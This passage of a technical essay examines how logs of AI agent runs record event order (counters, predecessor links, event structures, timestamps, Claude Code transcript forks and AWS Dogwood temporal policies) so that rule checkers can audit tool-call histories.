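The last row contains no false order, but it would be useless for most rules. The check result e5 and the refund e14 would be in different chains, so even R1 would fail. Separate counters encode order only partially, and they need links to show where one sequence starts another or passes a result to it.

Apache SkyWalking, an open-source software-monitoring project, uses per-stream numbering in its AI Sessionizer, which converts transcripts from several agent products into one format. The project's *Glossary* defines a stream as an ordered continuity boundary. Each child agent gets its own stream, and the software never checks whether a conversation continues from one stream into another. Typed relations record what passes between streams. For example, `starts` connects the call that launched a child agent to the child's stream.

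According to Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data*, each record has a line number and an address. The line number, `ord`, gives the record's position in its original source, counting from 1. The address is a pair, {seq, row}, that refers to the collector's copy of the transcript. The collector writes this copy to files that nobody edits afterwards. `seq` is the file's number in the session, and `row` is the line within that file. A third number, `block`, can identify one part of a record, such as a single tool call.

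The `seq` counter covers all streams in the session and follows the order in which the files landed in storage. Suppose that each event in the example takes one line, and that the collector copies the main transcript as far as e14, then S's transcript, then the rest of the main one:

| Event | Stream and `ord` | Address {seq, row} |
|---|---|---|
| e11 | main, 11 | {1, 11} |
| e14 | main, 12 | {1, 12} |
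| e12 | S, 1 | {2, 1} |
| e13 | S, 2 | {2, 2} |
| e15 | main, 13 | {3, 1} |
| e16 | main, 14 | {3, 2} |

Sorting these records by address puts the refund above the notes. If the collector had copied S's transcript first, S's events would come before e11, the event that started S, and the sorted list would not even be a linear extension. Addresses are for finding records, and only `ord` within one stream gives the order in which the agent's runtime wrote them.

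### Gaps, filtering and late arrivals

When positions are consecutive integers, a missing number reveals a missing record. Apache SkyWalking's verification command checks that `ord` counts up from 1 without gaps in each stream, and that every record starts at the byte after the previous one ended. Without these checks, a conversation with a lost file would look like a complete but shorter one.

Sequence numbers are not enough to detect events missing from the end of a stream, because 1 to 11 is a complete sequence whether or not there was a twelfth event. Each SkyWalking file therefore ends with a record count and a digest, and the software compares the last record it holds with a saved marker of how far the collector had read.

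A gap does not change the order of the remaining events. If e4 is missing, 3 is still less than 5. The missing content causes the harm: without e5, R1 reports an unchecked refund, and without e13, R2 finds nothing.

Filtering creates similar gaps deliberately. For example, a developer might remove the policy check from a trace before sharing it. If the remaining events keep their numbers, comparisons still work, but readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a loss. Renumbering hides the gap and breaks every stored reference to an old position. It also makes e6 appear to come directly after e3 when e4 and e5 have been removed. A rule about direct succession, or any definition of "next" based on consecutive numbers, would then give a different answer for the same run.

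Late arrivals are worse if a central log assigns the numbers. Suppose S's transcript reaches the log after the main agent has sent its email. The email is then at position 14, and S's two events get positions 15 and 16. R2 passes, but so does any version of R4 that treats earlier events as possible influences, even though the email did depend on the notes. Inserting the late records where they belong would require renumbering everything after them.

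Per-stream counters avoid this problem because each agent can number its own events without coordinating with the others. S's records are (S, 1) and (S, 2) no matter when they arrive. But until they arrive, a checker cannot tell from the main stream's numbers that anything is missing.

### Recovering the partial order from many logs

When the same task runs many times, comparing the logs can reveal which parts of their order are accidental. If an agent sometimes runs the policy check before the lookup and sometimes after it, neither step has to wait for the other. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical method, BPOP, for tasks with stable steps, such as setting up cloud servers.

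The method assumes a hidden partial order over the task's actions. It represents each action as a short list of numbers, and one action must precede another if its number is larger in every place. It then treats each log as a series of choices. At every step the agent chooses among the actions whose prerequisites are complete, a set called the frontier, and tends to pick one that many later actions depend on. For an action a on the frontier F, the probability of being next is

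P(a) = (1 − ε) · (1 + S(a))^β / Σ_{b∈F} (1 + S(b))^β + ε / |R|.

S(a) is the number of remaining actions that depend on a, R is the set of remaining actions, and β controls how strong the preference is. The small constant ε allows for noise, so an action outside the frontier has probability ε/|R| instead of zero. A sampling procedure then searches for partial orders that make the logs probable and estimates, for each pair of actions, the probability that one must come before the other. By default, the method keeps every precedence whose probability is at least one third.

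Working step by step avoids counting linear extensions. On a workflow with 22 tasks, the researchers' sampling took two hours. They estimated that an older Bayesian method, which needs those counts, would have taken more than 1,000 hours.

The researchers tested BPOP on two scientific workflows and on six cloud tasks with 5 to 12 steps, for which cloud architects had specified the correct graphs. The cloud data included 54 logs from agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models, and synthetic logs sampled from the correct graphs with added noise. The synthetic logs let them control coverage, the share of truly unordered pairs that appear in both orders somewhere in the data.

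With full coverage and one noise setting, BPOP had an F1 score of 0.95 on the cloud tasks, against 0.60 for the best competing method. F1 combines the share of inferred links that are correct with the share of correct links found. Scores across the wider set of noise settings were lower and depended heavily on coverage, rising from 0.41 at 80% coverage to 0.87 at 90%.

On the larger scientific workflow, with 41 tasks and 95% coverage, BPOP found 44 of 48 true links and added 20 false ones. The researchers consider false links safer than missing ones, because a false link only makes a program wait, while a missing link can make a step run too early. But a false link is not safe for an R1-style rule, because it could make a check appear to precede a refund when the two were independent.

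A single log cannot support this inference, because every pair appears in one order only and coverage is zero. The log fits a partial order with no constraints, and it also fits one in which each event had to follow the one before it. BPOP's formula gives the log a higher probability under the second order, because the frontier then never contains more than one action and each step gets the highest possible probability.

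Two well-chosen logs can be enough to recover a partial order. The orders e3 e6 e7 e8 e4 e5 and e4 e5 e3 e6 e7 e8 agree only on the pairs within each chain, so their intersection is exactly the two chains. In general, a partial order on m events, with m at least 4, is the intersection of at most ⌊m/2⌋ of its linear extensions. Real runs rarely produce the linear extensions needed, and an agent that behaves consistently may produce nearly the same log every time.

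Even a perfectly recovered order describes the task, so it can't show whether a particular run followed a rule such as R1. Suppose some agents issue the refund before the policy check returns, and the job still succeeds. BPOP would correctly leave the two steps unordered, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the check had passed before each refund was issued.

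## Successor and predecessor links

A schema can also record an event's place in a run by storing the identifier of a neighbouring event instead of a number. A successor link points to the event that follows, and a predecessor link points to the event that the current one continues from. In a single chain, both carry the same information. But a program that appends records to a log can write only predecessor links as it goes, because when it writes e5, e4 already has an identifier and e6 doesn't exist yet.

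### From "next" to "before" and back

Suppose first that the links form one chain in log order, and that `Next(x, y)` means y directly follows x. Two rules derive the whole order:

```
Before(x, y) :- Next(x, y).
Before(x, z) :- Before(x, y), Next(y, z).
```

The example's sixteen events need only fifteen links, from which the rules derive the same 120 ordered pairs as the integer positions did. Recursion replaces the `<` comparison. Without recursion, a rule that lists k links connects only events exactly k steps apart, so R1 would need nine `Next` facts to get from the policy check result to the refund.

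Intermediate relations extend the reach:

```
Two(x, z)  :- Next(x, y), Next(y, z).
Four(x, z) :- Two(x, y), Two(y, z).
```

Ten rules of this kind connect events 1,024 steps apart. The limit is still there, and the author fixes it when writing the rules.

Adding negation doesn't remove the limit. Without recursion, Datalog rules with negation can express only what first-order logic can. By Gaifman's locality theorem, every first-order formula φ(x, y) has a radius r that depends on the formula and not on the trace. If the events within r links of the pair (a, b) form the same pattern as those within r links of (c, d), then φ is true of both pairs or of neither.

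Suppose φ defined `Before`. Take a long chain of events of one kind, and choose a and b far from both ends, with a before b and more than 2r + 1 links between them. The surroundings of the pair (a, b) are two separate stretches of 2r + 1 events, one centered on a and the other on b. The pair (b, a) has the same surroundings, so φ is either true of both pairs or false of both. But `Before` is true only of (a, b), so φ does not define it.

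Under R1, labels such as "passed check" and "refund" do not let a first-order formula determine which event came first. If one trace has more than 2r ordinary messages before, between and after a check and a refund, and a second trace is identical except that the two events are swapped, then every stretch of radius r occurs equally often in both. By a related theorem of Hanf's, no first-order formula of that radius can tell the traces apart. The two runs still have distinct traces, which rules with recursion can separate.

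Fixed limits also fail in practice. In Claude Code's transcripts, model responses carry no identifier for the prompt they answer, so Apache SkyWalking's converter follows predecessor links back until it finds one. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* reports that this took one to seven steps in a sample of 400 response records. However, Apache SkyWalking's *Conversation Assembly* reports that 140 of 44,973 records need more than seven. The converter allows 64 steps, and the limit is there only to stop corrupt data from causing an endless loop.

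In the other direction, "next" follows from "before" without recursion:

```
Between(x, z) :- Before(x, y), Before(y, z).
Next(x, z)    :- Before(x, z), not Between(x, z).
```

Defining `Next` from `Before` requires negation. Suppose e5 has not reached the log yet, and the only fact about its neighbours is `Before(e4, e6)`. The engine correctly derives `Next(e4, e6)`. When e5 arrives, the log gains `Before(e4, e5)` and `Before(e5, e6)`, and the engine has to withdraw `Next(e4, e6)`. A positive Datalog program cannot do this because it is monotone, meaning that new facts never remove earlier conclusions.

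Links are more fragile than positions when records go missing. If the log loses e8, e9 links to a missing record, and 56 of the 105 pairs among the other fifteen events lose their order. Positions would still order all 105 pairs correctly. The dangling link does at least show that a record is missing. A program that removes e8 on purpose can preserve the order by linking e9 to e7.

### One predecessor link per event

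Now let the chain branch. Each event in the example except e1 stores one fact `Pred(y, x)`, meaning that y continues from x. Several events may name the same predecessor, and those events are its children. The result is a tree:

```
e1 - e2 -+- e3 - e6 - e7 - e8 -+- e9 - e10
         |                     |
         +- e4 - e5            +- e11 -+- e14 - e15 - e16

|

+- e12 - e13
```

The recursion is the same as before, but it now computes ancestry:

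```
Ancestor(x, y) :- Pred(y, x).
Ancestor(x, z) :- Ancestor(x, y), Pred(z, y).
```

In a tree there is only one way back from any event, so `Ancestor(x, y)` means that x is earlier in y's own branch. If R3's "same task" means the same branch, one condition covers both "earlier" and "in the same task":

```
Approved(r) :- Refund(r), Approval(a), Ancestor(a, r).
```

The path back from the refund, e14, runs through e11, e8, e7, e6, e3, e2 and e1. It does not include the abandoned approval, e10, so R3 correctly fails. If the user had never rewound and the agent had continued from e10, the path would include e10 and R3 would hold. With integer positions, these two runs had identical records. If the user later switches back to branch A, a refund there has e10 among its ancestors, so the links also handle that case correctly, which the `Undone` rule for positions did not.

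Cloudflare's *Sessions* describes an experimental interface that, like Claude Code, stores an agent's messages as a tree.

### The missing join

The path that settles R3 gives the wrong answer for R1. The model turn e11 had both e5 and e8 in its context, but its only link goes to e8. No path leads from e14 back to e5, so the engine cannot derive `Checked(e14)` and reports an unchecked refund. If e11 linked to e5 instead, R1 would hold, but the order record would drop out of the refund's ancestry, and a rule that requires a lookup before a refund would raise a false alarm.

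The same thing happens at e15, where S's report reaches the main agent. If e15 points to e14, the customer notes are not among the email's ancestors, and a version of R4 based on ancestry misses a real breach. R3 is right in this example, but partly by luck. If the model had requested the approval in parallel with another call, a valid approval could have been on the path the next turn doesn't point to.

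No rule can fix this using the links alone. Another program could start the next model turn as soon as the lookup returns, without waiting for the policy check. The check would still pass, but its result would never reach the model. Both programs store the same fifteen links, so the links can't distinguish their runs, even though R1 holds under happens-before in one run and fails in the other.

A program can keep the missing events in the ancestry by threading parallel work onto one path, with each call continuing from the last result of the one before it. That brings back some spurious order. In the example, the choices compare as follows with a single counter for the whole run:

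| Encoding | Pairs put in order | Concurrent pairs wrongly ordered | Pairs wrongly ordered across branches | Happens-before pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter for the whole run | 120 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| One link, parallel work on separate paths | 78 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One link, the two tool calls threaded together | 102 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| One link, all events of a branch threaded together | 108 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

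The last encoding gives the correct result for R1 and R3 and detects the breach of R4. But it also puts the notes before the refund, so if R2 is about influence, checking it produces a false alarm. Recording the join itself requires allowing an event to have more than one predecessor. Git records merges this way, with one commit listing two or more parents.

### Parallel calls and alternative branches

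An obvious repair for R1 is to count more than the direct ancestors as the refund's past. Wherever the path back from e14 passes a fork, the rule could add the events on the other side. The path passes three forks, and the links have the same shape at each one:

| Fork | Events on the other side | Part of the refund's past? |
|---|---|---|
| e2 | e4, e5 | Yes, because e11 read the check result |
| e8 | e9, e10 | No, because the user abandoned that branch |
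| e11 | e12, e13 | No, because S had not reported yet |

Adding all three gives the right verdict on R1 but the wrong verdicts on R2 and R3, because the notes trigger R2 and the abandoned approval satisfies R3. Adding none gives the right verdicts on R2 and R3 but the wrong one on R1.

Prime event structures, which Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel introduced in 1981 in work on models of concurrent computation, keep these cases apart. A prime event structure is a set of events with two relations. Causality, written x ≤ y, is a partial order, and it means that y cannot occur unless x has occurred. Conflict, written x # y, means that no history contains both events. Conflict is symmetric, no event conflicts with itself, and one axiom connects the two relations:

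if x # y and y ≤ z, then x # z.

In words, any event that follows from one alternative also conflicts with the other. The usual definition also requires every event to have finitely many causes, which is true of any log. Two events are concurrent if they are neither ordered nor in conflict. A possible history, called a configuration, is a set of events that contains every cause of its members and no two conflicting events.

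For the example, take happens-before among the sixteen logged events as causality, including the joins at e9, e11 and e15, and record a single conflict, e9 # e11. The conflict between the approval and the refund follows in two steps. Since e9 # e11 and e11 ≤ e14, the axiom gives e9 # e14. Since conflict is symmetric and e9 ≤ e10, it then gives e14 # e10. Datalog can do the same:

```
Conflict(x, y) :- Alternative(x, y).
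Conflict(y, x) :- Conflict(x, y).
Conflict(x, z) :- Conflict(x, y), HB(y, z).
```

Applying the rules to `Alternative(e9, e11)` puts both events of branch A in conflict with all six events of branch B. Of the 120 pairs of events, 12 are in conflict, 98 are ordered and 10 are concurrent. The two largest configurations both contain e1 to e8; one adds e9 and e10, and the other adds e11 to e16.

The three forks now have different descriptions. The check result is a cause of the refund (e5 ≤ e14), the approval conflicts with it, and the notes are concurrent with it. The absence of conflict between two paths does not show that they have joined, since neither the paths out of e2 nor those out of e11 conflict. A schema therefore has to record both the alternatives and the joins. If it omits the conflict, the approval and the refund look concurrent, as though the agent had worked on both branches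 at once.

Causality in the event structure has to follow what was in the language model's context, so influence that reaches branch B through the user's memory needs a separate relation. Suppose instead that a program logs the rewind as an event, and the rules treat everything the user saw before it as a cause of what came after. Then e9 ≤ e10 ≤ e11, but e11 # e9, so the axiom gives e11 # e11, which the definition forbids.

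### Forks in Claude Code's transcripts

Most Claude Code transcript records have an identifier, `uuid`, and a predecessor link, `parentUuid`, which identifies an earlier record. *Claude Code Session Files* (2025), an outside description of the format, defines `parentUuid` as the identifier of the previous message. Each record has at most one predecessor link.

The most detailed account of how these links behave comes from claude-code-log, an open-source program that turns the transcripts into readable web pages. It is an outside project's reading of the format, based on transcripts its developers have seen. According to its design document, *DAG-Based Message Architecture*, the program used to sort messages by timestamp and then move some of them with special-case corrections. This worked tolerably when the main agent waited for each subagent. It broke down when subagents ran in the background,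 when several agents sent messages at once, and when two sessions shared an opening and then diverged. The program now takes its order from the links. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph. With one link per record, the graph is more narrowly a set of trees.)

The links have complications of their own, because Claude Code often splits one model response over several records. Suppose it had recorded the turn e2, with its two parallel calls. The second call continues from the first, and so does the first call's result:

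```
lookup_order call -+- order record
                   |
                   +- policy_check call - "passed" - next model turn
```

The first call has two children although nobody rewound anything, so a program that treats every fork as a rewind would show two branches. The order record is also missing from the next turn's ancestry. In this layout, R1 holds, but a rule that requires a lookup before any refund does not. If the model had listed the calls in the opposite order, both results would be reversed.

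Claude-code-log looks at what lies beneath each child to decide what a fork means. It treats attachments, progress markers and acknowledgements from hooks (scripts that run at set points) as bookkeeping. Its main rules are:

| Children of one record | Interpretation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result with only bookkeeping beneath it, and a second call that continues | Parallel calls | Put the result on the path before the second call |
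| A second call that leads nowhere, and a tool result that continues | Leftover call | Put the call on the path before the result |
| A tool result with only bookkeeping beneath it, and a progress marker that leads to the next call | Parallel calls | Add the result and continue through the marker |
| Bookkeeping, with at most one ordinary child | No fork | Fold the bookkeeping into the path |
| Several ordinary children with the same timestamp | Records that Claude Code rewrote during compaction | Follow the first child only |
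| Several ordinary children with different timestamps | Rewind | Show separate branches |

The phrase "only bookkeeping beneath it" requires both recursion and negation:

```
Continues(x)   :- Pred(y, x), Conversational(y).
Continues(x)   :- Pred(y, x), Continues(y).
Bookkeeping(x) :- Event(x), not Continues(x).
```

Here `Conversational` covers user and assistant messages. An earlier version of the program checked only a result's immediate children, where a single hook acknowledgement was enough to make it report a false fork. All 22 false forks in one test file of 1,594 entries followed this pattern. The search needs unlimited depth because chains of progress markers beneath a parallel call regularly exceed 20 records. Because the test relies on negation, a new record can change its result, so a path that is a dead end in a live transcript may continue a moment later.

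The program no longer normally sorts records by timestamp, but it still uses timestamps to tell two kinds of fork apart. Two messages that a user typed at different moments have different times, whereas a record rewritten during compaction keeps its old time. The document reports that every fork in its test data clearly fit one of these two cases. That is reasonable evidence for those transcripts, but the distinction depends on how Claude Code currently writes records. If the program can't reach every record by following the links, it sorts the whole session by timestamp instead.

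These rules give the right verdicts on R1 and R3 in the example. The two tool calls end up on one path, so e5 and e8 are both ancestors of the refund. The model turns e9 and e11 have different timestamps, so they remain separate branches and the approval doesn't count.

Linking the calls in sequence makes the page easier to read, but it can cause a rule checker to make errors. If a model requests `read_file` on the customer notes and `send_email` in the same response, the program places the notes before the email call, even though the model wrote the email before seeing them. R4 would then report a breach that did not happen.

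### Where the links are reliable

Apache SkyWalking independently examined the same format in about 2,900 transcript files from one developer's machine. It found 4,073 forks, each with exactly two children. In 3,905 forks the children were a tool call and a tool result, and in 160 they were an assistant record and a provider error. At most eight forks could have been rewinds, so treating every fork on this machine as a rewind would have been wrong at least 99.8% of the time. A developer who rewinds often would produce a different mix.

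Missing joins were also common. SkyWalking tried to rebuild the message list behind each model call by following the links backward. In 33,798 of 86,687 calls (39%), the resulting list contained a tool call without its result, which Anthropic's API would reject. Only 0.49% of records in main transcripts and 1.69% in subagent transcripts were forks, but they affected many calls because each call's list includes the earlier conversation. A result missing from one list is therefore missing from the list for every later call on the path.

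A forward walk that collects the records of one response may stop early, because that response's own tool results can appear between those records. This walk dropped a tool call in 18.9% of the responses that contained tool calls.

SkyWalking's converter therefore groups the records of a response by message identifier, pairs calls with results by call identifier, and reads the order from the lines of the file, rather than rebuilding conversations from the links. With this method, calls and results matched in 2,622 of 2,623 files. This is good evidence that no results went missing, which R1 requires, but little evidence about R3, because the lines of an abandoned branch remain in the file above those of its replacement.

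The converter walks back along the links to find which prompt a record belongs to. A single link per record is enough for this, because each record belongs to one prompt. A single link is not always enough to find what a model call had read, because a call can draw on several results at once.

Claude Code rewrites some earlier records when it compacts a conversation. SkyWalking found that the rewritten records included results from parallel calls that were off the main path and, in two of the ten files examined, left out whole abandoned runs. This suggests that Claude Code can distinguish a parallel result from an abandoned branch, even though `parentUuid` doesn't record the difference.

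### What Anthropic documents

Anthropic's older guide, *Session Management*, shows `parentUuid` in one sample record without explaining it. Anthropic's newer *Persist sessions to external storage* tells developers who store transcripts elsewhere to treat each entry as opaque, saving and returning it unchanged. It also offers a function for reading a conversation, `getSessionMessages`, which returns the linked chain that the agent would see on resuming. Wang's (2026) Anthropic tutorial, *Building a session browser*, uses the same function so that developers needn't write their own parser. None of these pages explains what a fork means or how to recognise parallel calls.

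Outside readers interpret an empty `parentUuid` differently. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* treats it as the start of a turn. *Claude Code Session Files* says it appears on the first message and on the first record after a compaction. *DAG-Based Message Architecture* lists six kinds of record that can legitimately begin a chain, including hook output. A rule checker based on any of these readings could break if the next version of Claude Code writes its records differently.

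According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, deliberate branching instead copies the conversation so far into a new session. In the software development kit, the fork function gives the copied messages new identifiers, and Wang shows that a developer can choose the last message to copy. Each branch is then a separate transcript, so two alternatives no longer appear as children of one record, but the shared events exist twice. If the user had forked the example at e8, each transcript would have its own copy of e1 to e8, and counting lookups across both would give four attempts when the agent made two.

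Compaction cuts the chain in a single session. The record that marks it has an empty `parentUuid`, and a second field, `logicalParentUuid`, points to the last message before the cut. SkyWalking found this on all 27 such records that it examined. If an approval came before the compaction and the refund after it, ancestry through `parentUuid` alone would miss the approval, and R3 would raise a false alarm. Two rules reconnect the chain:

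```
Pred(y, x) :- ParentUuid(y, x).
Pred(y, x) :- LogicalParentUuid(y, x).
```

The reconnected chain shows what came before the refund, although the model may have had only a summary of it. `getSessionMessages` returns the shorter chain. In Anthropic's example, a session has 503 stored entries and the function returns 18 messages. A developer who checks R3 on those 18 messages might miss an approval that the user gave.

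## Timestamps

Positions and links can show which of two events came first, but not how much time passed between them. A timestamp is a clock reading stored with an event, and it lets a rule measure that time. For example, a refund desk might accept a policy check only if the refund follows within ten minutes:

```
Fresh(r) :- Refund(r), At(r, t), Passed(p), At(p, s), s < t, t <= s + 600.
```

`At(e, t)` means that e happened at second t. Suppose one accurate clock gave the example run these times, counted from the user's request:

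| Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt at `lookup_order` | e3, 1.0 | e6, 6.0 |
| `policy_check` | e4, 1.1 | e5, 2.4 |
| Retry of `lookup_order` | e7, 6.2 | e8, 7.1 |
| S's `read_file` call | e12, 30.0 | e13, 30.8 |
| `issue_refund` | e14, 31.0 | not logged |

The refund came 28.6 seconds after the check passed, so the engine derives `Fresh(e14)`. Positions 5 and 14 alone don't show whether the gap was a second or a week.

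Deadlines also need timestamps, but they are harder to check. If the agent must email the customer within an hour of a refund, a checker can't report a breach until the hour is over and all email records from that hour have reached the log.

### One time or two

A trace can store a single time for each operation or a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's spans do the second. A trace with one time per event holds the same information if it logs the start and end of each call as separate events and links them, as the example does with e4 and e5. The two times let a rule compare whole operations:

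```
EndsBefore(a, b) :- Op(a, s1, f1), Op(b, s2, f2), f1 < s2.
Overlaps(a, b)   :- Op(a, s1, f1), Op(b, s2, f2), a != b, s1 <= f2, s2 <= f1.
```

Here `Op(a, s1, f1)` means that operation a ran from s1 to f1. The first lookup took five seconds and overlapped with the policy check.

| Rule | One time per operation | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| A refund at most ten minutes after the check passed | Yes, if the check's time marks its end | Yes |
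| No lookup may take more than 30 seconds | No | Yes |
| No two payments may run at once | No | Yes |
| No email that depends on the customer notes | No | No |

Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning* describes a Datalog dialect that attaches a start and an end to individual facts. Its intervals include both ends, so the interval from midnight on 1 January to midnight on 2 January lasts 24 hours and one nanosecond. Two payments therefore overlap if one ends at the instant the next begins, which would not happen if intervals excluded their end.

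Start and end times can also express some concurrency that single times can't. In the example, e12 happens before e13, and the refund e14 is concurrent with both. With one time per event, e14 would need the same time as both e12 and e13 to remain unordered, but then those two would also have equal times and the record would lose their order. A refund call with a start and an end could overlap both.

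### Two chains always acquire a false order

With two independent chains, start and end times fail too. Suppose one subagent makes call a and then call b, another makes call c and then call d, and neither subagent hears from the other. Write s(x) for the start of a call and f(x) for its end. The calls within each subagent are in sequence, so

f(a) < s(b) and f(c) < s(d).

A correct record would put neither subagent's calls before the other's. But whatever the times are, a ends before d starts or c ends before b starts. To prove this, suppose neither is true. Then s(d) ≤ f(a) and s(b) ≤ f(c), and the four inequalities form a loop:

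s(d) ≤ f(a) < s(b) ≤ f(c) < s(d).

No time is earlier than itself, so at least one of the two orders must appear in the record, and it is spurious. In the first timing below there are two:

| Timing | a | b | c | d | Spurious order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step | 0–1 | 2–3 | 0–1 | 2–3 | a before d, c before b |
| Staggered | 0–4 | 5–8 | 1–2 | 3–7 | c before b |

Timestamps can impose more false orderings when subagents make longer chains of calls. Suppose each of two subagents makes n calls in sequence. Two calls begin to overlap when the later one starts. Since each subagent runs one call at a time, each start begins at most one overlap, and the first start begins none. At most 2n − 1 of the n² pairs can therefore overlap, and timestamps impose a false order on the remaining pairs, which number at least (n − 1)². With ten calls each, that is at least 81 of 100 pairs.

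Peter Fishburn proved the theorem behind this in 1970. An interval order is a partial order whose elements can each be given a start and an end so that x comes before y exactly when x ends before y starts. By Fishburn's theorem, a finite partial order is an interval order exactly when it contains no a, b, c and d such that a is before b, c is before d, and no other pair among the four is ordered. The loop above proves one direction.

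For the other direction, let P(x) be the set of elements before x. If P(b) contained some a that P(d) lacked, and P(d) contained some c that P(b) lacked, then a, b, c and d would form the forbidden pattern. So without the pattern, any two of these sets are equal or one contains the other, and we can number the distinct sets from smallest to largest as P₀ ⊂ P₁ ⊂ P₂ ⊂ …. The interval for each x starts at the number of P(x) and ends at the highest number whose set doesn't contain x. Then x belongs to P(y) exactly when x's interval ends before y's starts, so the intervals reproduce the order.

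The happens-before relation in the example run contains the forbidden pattern, because e3 happens before e6, e4 happens before e5, and neither call affects the other. No assignment of start and end times to the sixteen events can reproduce this relation.

False order also leads to collapse. In the staggered timing, c ended at 2 and b started at 5. A run in which the first subagent waited for c's result before making call b could have the same times. A rule based only on the times can't distinguish that run from one in which the subagents never communicated.

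### Ties and disagreeing clocks

Two events can have the same timestamp because the clock is too coarse to separate them. With times in whole seconds, S's request for the notes (30.0) and the notes themselves (30.8) would both get 30. A rule that uses `<` then puts neither first, and one that uses `<=` puts each before the other. For R1, `<` may raise a false alarm, and `<=` may accept a check that passed just after the refund. Storing each event's position alongside its time breaks ties within one stream.

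Timestamps in finer units are less likely to tie. Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for access rules, stores times in milliseconds, according to Cedar's *datetime extension*. It uses Unix time, in which every day has 86,400 seconds, so a leap second has no distinct timestamp. Cedar has no function for reading the current time, which leaves leap seconds to the application.

Clocks on different machines can disagree (clock skew). Suppose S runs on a machine whose clock is half a second fast. The notes are then timestamped 31.3 instead of 30.8, so they appear to arrive after the refund, and R2 passes a check based on clock time. If S's clock were instead a second slow and the main agent had started S at 29.5, S's first call would be timestamped 29.0, before S existed. That error is easy to spot because a subagent can't act before it is started. The fast clock produces no such contradiction,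 because e13 and e14 are concurrent and could have occurred in either order.

If every clock is within E seconds of the true time, a rule can allow for the error:

```
SurelyBefore(x, y)   :- At(x, s), At(y, t), s + 2*E < t.
PossiblyBefore(x, y) :- At(x, s), At(y, t), s < t + 2*E.
```

R1 should use `SurelyBefore`, because a false order can hide a breach of R1. R2 should use `PossiblyBefore`, because a missing order can hide a breach of R2. If E is half a second, the policy check surely came before the refund, but the notes and the refund are only 0.2 seconds apart, which is too close to establish their order. A clock reading t with a known error E is an interval from t − E to t + E, so Fishburn's limit also applies to `SurelyBefore`.

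Even one machine's clock can jump backwards when the operating system corrects it. Programs therefore usually measure durations with a monotonic clock, which never goes back but can't be compared with a clock on another machine. (Logical clocks avoid skew by counting events instead of seconds, so they can't measure elapsed time at all.)

### When it happened and when the log heard of it

An event's occurrence time may differ from its recording time. If the notes that S received at 30.8 reach the log only at 40.0, a checker that enforces R2 permits the refund at 31.0. An auditor will later find the breach only if they sort the trace by occurrence time rather than recording time.

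Determining whether the run broke the rule requires the occurrence time, and determining whether the checker could have known requires the recording time. Explaining a past decision takes both, so a schema that keeps only one leaves one of these questions unanswerable. The sender usually supplies the occurrence time, which may be wrong because of a faulty clock or deliberate falsification. A central log can assign every recording time from one clock, which removes skew, but those times include each record's transit delay.

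### Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language for writing rules over timestamped histories of agent actions. The specification and a reference implementation are open source, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses Dogwood at the gateway that an agent's tool calls pass through. A policy engine there permits or denies each call before the tool runs.

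Dogwood extends Cedar, which judges each request on its own. Existing Cedar rules still work, and a new kind of clause, `when temporal`, can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition from the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an ordinary field. Cedar then makes the decision. The default is to deny, and any `forbid` rule that applies overrides every `permit`.

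AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event. AgentCore records a `request` event with the call's inputs for each authorized request. It records a `response` event with the inputs and outputs when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Every event also includes the requester's identity, the resource, a request identifier and a session identifier.

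R1 takes one condition in this language. The tool and field names here are for the refund desk:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Desk___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Desk___policy_check"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
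        output.status: "passed"
    }
};
```

`formerly within 24h` looks for a matching event in the last 24 hours. The fields beginning with `input` and `output` belong to the earlier event, and `context.input.orderId` is the order number in the refund request awaiting a decision. In the example, e5 matches, so the engine permits e14. The agent also needs a plain `permit` for `policy_check`, because otherwise the engine would deny the check and record an error instead of a response.

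The policy is slightly stricter than R1, which sets no time limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* requires every temporal condition to have a time window of at most 24 hours. It also limits each policy to three temporal operators and each engine to 25 temporal policies.

The other main operator, `since within`, requires a condition to have held ever since some event. With it, a later failed check can cancel an earlier pass (order number omitted):

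```
!AgentCore::Action::"Desk___policy_check"::response{
    eventResource: resource, output.status: "failed" }
since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Desk___policy_check"::response{
    eventResource: resource, output.status: "passed" }
```

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) includes two rules for a banking agent that depend on elapsed time. The agent may trade only if it completed a price lookup in the last 30 seconds, and it is supposed to lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser. The published code for the second rule uses `unless` where it needs `when`, so it would permit trades only while the adviser is absent. Mistakes like this are easy to miss in a temporal rule, and InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis tools don't cover temporal conditions.

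### Time points and timestamps

Dogwood's temporal conditions come from metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which researchers developed for checking system logs against policies. "Metric" means that formulas can measure time, and "first-order" means that they can compare values such as order numbers. MFOTL treats a log as a sequence

(τ₀, D₀), (τ₁, D₁), (τ₂, D₂), …

where Dᵢ is the set of facts at step i and τᵢ is the clock reading. The index i is a time point, and τᵢ is its timestamp. Timestamps never decrease along the sequence, but several time points can share one. In standard MFOTL, the two operators mean the following at time point i:

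- `formerly within w φ` holds if there is some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w at which φ holds.
- `ψ since within w φ` holds if there is such a j and ψ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i.

The window uses timestamps, but "earlier" and "since" refer to time points, so a failed check can come after a pass with the same timestamp.

The distinction matters for running totals. In AWS's examples, a sum ranges over both an amount and a time point t, and `tp(t)` sets t to the position of the matching event. Two transfers of 2,000 dollars at different time points therefore count as two matches. If the sum ranged over the amount alone, both transfers would give the same match, amount = 2,000, and standard MFOTL would add it only once. Using the timestamp instead would usually work, but it would merge two equal transfers with the same timestamp.

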